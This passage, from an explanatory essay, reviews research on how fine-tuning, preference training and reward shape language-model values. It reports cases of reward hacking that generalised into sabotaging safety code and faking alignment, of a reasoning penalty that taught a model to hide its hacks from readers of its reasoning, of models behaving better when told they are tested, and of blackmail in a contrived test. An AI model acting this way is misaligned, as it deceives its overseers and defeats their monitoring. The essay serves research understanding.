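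Fine-tuning changed the models' opinions quickly, and the changes depended on which dataset was used. WildChat consists of real conversations with an older OpenAI model, and about 72% of its relevant answers are neutral. Alpaca consists of instructions and answers written by a model, and 67% of the relevant answers are supportive. After fine-tuning on WildChat, the smallest Llama model was 38 percentage points more likely to be neutral about immigration, and most of this change happened in the first 9% of training. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, it was 1 point more likely to be neutral and 15 points more likely to be supportive. Developers mainly use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, so these changes in opinion were unintended.

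Preference training usually changed much less. Bhatia and colleagues call its effect minimal, although one method raised support for action on climate change by 27 points. They argue that the better and worse answers in the standard data usually express the same opinion and differ in things like tone or length. If so, comparing them would teach the model almost nothing about which opinion to express, just as a network learns nothing from four answers that all receive the same reward.

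Bhatia and colleagues made a set of 9,453 questions, each with one supportive and one opposed answer, and always marked the supportive answer as better. A method called DPO, which makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one, raised support for immigration by 53 points. Another method, PPO, rewards the model's own answers but penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. It had no effect, though a weaker penalty allowed larger changes. When the opposed answers were marked as better instead, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposition.

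Most of these experiments didn't use reward to teach opinions, so their results don't show that reward is weak. In those that did, the effect depended on the method and on the opinions the model already had. Bhatia and colleagues began with pretrained models, so they couldn't measure how much pretraining had contributed.

In 2026, a team at Google DeepMind found a similar pattern in much larger models. It gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning. These models scored much like the released versions on tests involving ethical dilemmas about AI, harmful requests and opportunities to cheat at programming. The team warns that this may not hold for other companies' models or later versions of Gemini.

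It might not hold when developers design rewards to teach values. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded models for showing beneficial traits in realistic situations. The models then did better on dozens of tests, including some in areas outside their training, and the improvements persisted under adversarial pressure. This counts against the extreme view that reward has little lasting effect on values. The results don't establish why the traits spread. The models could have generalised because the situations were similar or because human text associates one good trait with another.

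### One cheat with two meanings

Bad behaviour can also spread from one task to others. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful or deceptive answers to some questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, it did so about 20% of the time. They called this emergent misalignment. The effect largely disappeared when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, even though the code was the same.

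This training used examples rather than reward, but the result suggests that a network learns something about who would write such code and why, as well as how to write it. The effect can be much smaller in other models. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute on an open model with 32 billion parameters, and misalignment rose by only about 4 percentage points on their tests (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*).

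In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, studied what happens when the bad behaviour earns a reward. They gave a model documents or instructions describing some ways to cheat at programming tasks. They then trained it by reward on tasks from Anthropic's own training programme where these cheats worked. One cheat was to end the program before any test could fail. Researchers call such cheating reward hacking, because the model gets the reward without doing the task.

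As the model learned to cheat, it also started misbehaving in ways that nobody had rewarded, such as sabotaging code for safety research and pretending to share its developers' goals. MacDiarmid and colleagues then repeated the training, but told the model in its instructions that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its misalignment on other tasks fell by 75% to 90%. Researchers call this technique inoculation prompting.

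This is the closest test so far of reward learning against transmitted content. Both versions of the model did the same thing and got the same reward, so if reward simply strengthened whatever the model had done, both should have changed in much the same way. The line about cheating changed only what the act meant. In most human writing, people who cheat also tend to lie and hide things, while people who look for loopholes because someone asked them to are just doing their job. Similarly, if two boys take biscuits from a jar, only the one without permission learns that he can get away with stealing.

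But shard theory itself suggests another possible explanation. The inoculated model earned its rewards with an unusual instruction in its prompt, which the later tests didn't include. Perhaps everything it learned was weaker without that instruction, whatever the instruction meant. Maxime Riché and Niels Warncke raised a similar concern about such experiments in 2026. To rule this out, researchers could compare instructions that are equally unusual but give cheating opposite meanings.

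Golechha and colleagues ran a similar experiment, training an open model with 7 billion parameters under six conditions, including instructions to cheat, instructions not to, and statements that cheating was acceptable or misaligned. The model learned to cheat under all six. But on the two tests that usually showed the most misalignment, models trained with inoculation prompts had the highest rates, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's result. The other cheating models weren't consistently misaligned. On one test, where a model could frame a colleague to gain more influence, misalignment rates ranged from 4% to 27% when the training instructions described the cheats. When the model had learned about the cheats from documents instead, the rate reached 65% in one run.

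Another replication, *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), supports Anthropic's result. Jose and Stastny gave Llama 3.3 70B a set of 103 programming problems with faulty tests that it could pass only by cheating, and trained it five times under each condition. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned, while those that had read that cheating was acceptable scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. The two replications shared some of their tests but used different models and programming problems, and it isn't clear what explains the disagreement. Anthropic's models may also have stronger ideas about cheating than most open models.

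### Teaching the meaning in advance

If meaning is so important, it might help to teach a model, before it receives any rewards, that cheating is acceptable. Jose and Stastny wrote about 56,000 documents (200 million tokens) explaining that reward hacking helps developers find weaknesses in their systems. After training on them, the model gave answers that favored reward hacking, defended it in debates and approved of the model's own cheating.

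It then learned to cheat without an inoculation prompt, and became more misaligned than the models that hadn't read the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in the five runs without documents. If the documents had made no difference, there would have been about a 1 in 126 chance that the four runs with documents had the four highest scores.

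So the model's stated beliefs wrongly predicted how later rewards would change it. Jose and Stastny think pretraining had already linked reward hacking with bad behaviour, and that their documents were too few to break the link and may have strengthened it. Millidge's theory would offer a reason why they might strengthen it, since a girl whose relatives keep telling her that pigs aren't filthy still hears about pigs and filth together.

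The same method worked when there was no old association to overcome. Jose and Stastny wrote another 19,000 documents saying that reward hackers tend to be consequentialists, who judge actions by their results. Learning to cheat doesn't normally make the model more consequentialist, and training on the documents alone didn't either. But a model trained on the documents before it learned to cheat gave significantly more consequentialist answers to moral questions.

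This is strong evidence for the joint account. Nobody rewarded the model for its moral views. It learned to cheat from the reward, and the documents determined which other traits came with cheating. According to Jose and Stastny, Chloe Li and colleagues (2026) found something similar: after models were trained on documents linking certain cheese preferences with pro-American values, training a model in one of these traits could produce the other. This is very close to the prediction about two invented groups, where rewarding kindness would also bring the admired group's food and manners.

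### Values hidden in numbers

In all these experiments, a reader could at least guess what the training text might teach. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues found an exception. They told a model that it loved owls and had it write long lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers and fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Lists from a misaligned model could also pass on misalignment, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

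The trait usually didn't pass between models that had started from different parameters. This suggests that the lists didn't contain a message about owls that any reader could pick up. An invented network with a single parameter, w, shows how a trait could pass through them anyway. Suppose the network produces these outputs:

next number = 3w

liking for owls = 2w

At first w is 1, so the next number is 3 and the liking for owls is 2. Training the teacher to like owls more raises w to 1.1, which raises its liking to 2.2 and changes its next number to 3.3. A student that starts with w = 1 and learns to write 3.3 must raise w to 1.1, so its liking for owls also rises to 2.2. A student built differently, with a liking for owls of 4 − 2w, would also start at 2, but learning to write 3.3 would lower its liking to 1.8. Real networks have billions of parameters, but Cloud, Le and colleagues proved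 a related result for a small training step when the teacher and student start out identical.

Neither account of human values predicts this. Nobody rewarded the student, so reward history can't explain its preference for owls. It learned by copying data whose meaning had nothing to do with owls, whereas cultural transmission normally passes on something a learner can observe or understand. People also don't start life with identical brains, so we have little reason to think a child could acquire values this way. The result is a reason to be careful about treating training data as culture, since some of what a network learns from text may be unrelated to its meaning.

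Subliminal learning could also make unwanted values hard to remove. Google DeepMind reported in June 2026 that deleting bad examples from fine-tuning data often works surprisingly poorly. The team studied three traits that appeared in fine-tuned Gemini models but not in other companies' models: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a contrived test. Subliminal learning may contribute, but the team discusses seven possible explanations.

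Telling the student about a trait during training may keep it from learning that trait. According to Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Daniel Tan and colleagues found in 2025 that this technique, called inoculation prompting, can prevent subliminal transmission as well as emergent misalignment. Inoculation sometimes works less well with longer training, according to the same blog. The effect on subliminal transmission is odd because a plain-language instruction blocks a trait that the data don't visibly contain. One possible explanation is that the instruction already produces the trait during training, so matching the teacher's outputs no longer requires changing the parameters.

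### A penalty that reached only the words

Reward can also make a model write less about reward hacking without making it hack less. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during training, while signs of it in the model's solutions increased by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

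If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Hacks the model didn't mention in its reasoning would have increased from about 11 to 46. Those it did mention would have fallen from about 89 to 80, so anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was hacking less.

In a similar run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. This suggests that the penalty made the model stop mentioning hacks in the first run. It doesn't show that the penalty increased hacking, which may have become more common because it often earned a reward.

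A reward account explains this well. The penalty made certain words less likely, but the model could avoid those words and keep hacking. Similarly, the girl who gets scolded only when she talks about ham sandwiches may learn to eat them quietly. If reward spreads along the associations in human text, a penalty for talking about cheating might also discourage cheating. Any such effect here was too weak to stop hacking from increasing, but this was one small run with several pressures acting at once. In December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* proposed a way to measure how much each training pressure contributes to a trait, which could help separate the effect of such a penalty from the effect of rewards for hacking.

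### Do short tests measure values?

Most of these experiments measure values by asking a model questions or putting it in a short made-up situation. Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Within*, show how much the results can depend on the format. They wrote 9,261 everyday situations based on descriptions of social norms in 75 countries and gave them to three open models with 8 to 27 billion parameters. In one situation, a guest hands a wrapped present to the host of a birthday party, and the documented norm in Indonesia is to open it later.

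When the question named the country and offered two options, the models chose the one that fitted the local norm 76% to 87% of the time. When they gave advice in their own words, 58% to 75% of their answers fitted the local norm. A multiple-choice test would therefore have overstated how sensitive they were to other cultures in practice.

The models also defaulted to Anglophone norms. When a question didn't name a country, their advice fitted the norms of five English-speaking countries 22 to 26 percentage points more often than those of other countries. Naming the country reduced this gap to between 7 and 9 points. A test that doesn't name a country would therefore make the models' values look more Anglophone than a test that names one such as Indonesia.

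A single false sentence had an even larger effect. When the question said that people in Indonesia open presents immediately, the models usually gave advice consistent with that. Across all the countries, such statements reduced the share of fitting advice to between 16% and 43%. When Arif and colleagues blocked the false sentence inside the smallest model while it was answering, the share rose from 18% to 58%, about the same as without the sentence. The model had learned the norm but followed what the user had just said, so it is hard to say whether its "value" was the norm or agreement with the user.

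Results also depend on how researchers score the answers. Golechha and colleagues found that the original tests for emergent misalignment sometimes counted gibberish, confusion or a misread question as misaligned, especially in smaller models, so they replaced the scoring system. They also found that one of their misaligned models behaved better when told in its instructions that it was being tested, and that this helped more than telling it to behave well. They tested only two models and aren't confident in the effect, but if it is real, a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would.

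Some of these problems also affect research on people, who answer differently when they know someone is watching. But an experimenter could usually also observe how a person behaves outside the questionnaire, as with Masha's lunches. A language model can write as an observant Muslim in one conversation and as a butcher in the next, and it isn't obvious that either role hides the model's real opinion.

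This isn't a serious problem under Pope and Turner's broad definition of a value as an influence on decisions. A short test can measure such an influence, but only in the context the test creates. Tice and colleagues' questions are reasonable evidence of what a network picks when offered two options, but OpenAI's results show that these choices can be poor predictors of behaviour in longer tasks.

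If a value is an ideal that someone endorses and keeps to under pressure, a single answer is very weak evidence that a model holds one. A model trained on Jose and Stastny's documents endorsed its new belief and defended it in debate, which is more than most questionnaires test, but the belief still didn't have the expected effect once the model was trained with rewards. Jose and Stastny suggest using later training to test how deep a belief goes. In the Indonesian party example, one could check whether a model still advises the host to leave the present wrapped when a user insists otherwise, when the question comes up in the middle of a long task, and after the model has been rewarded for something unrelated.
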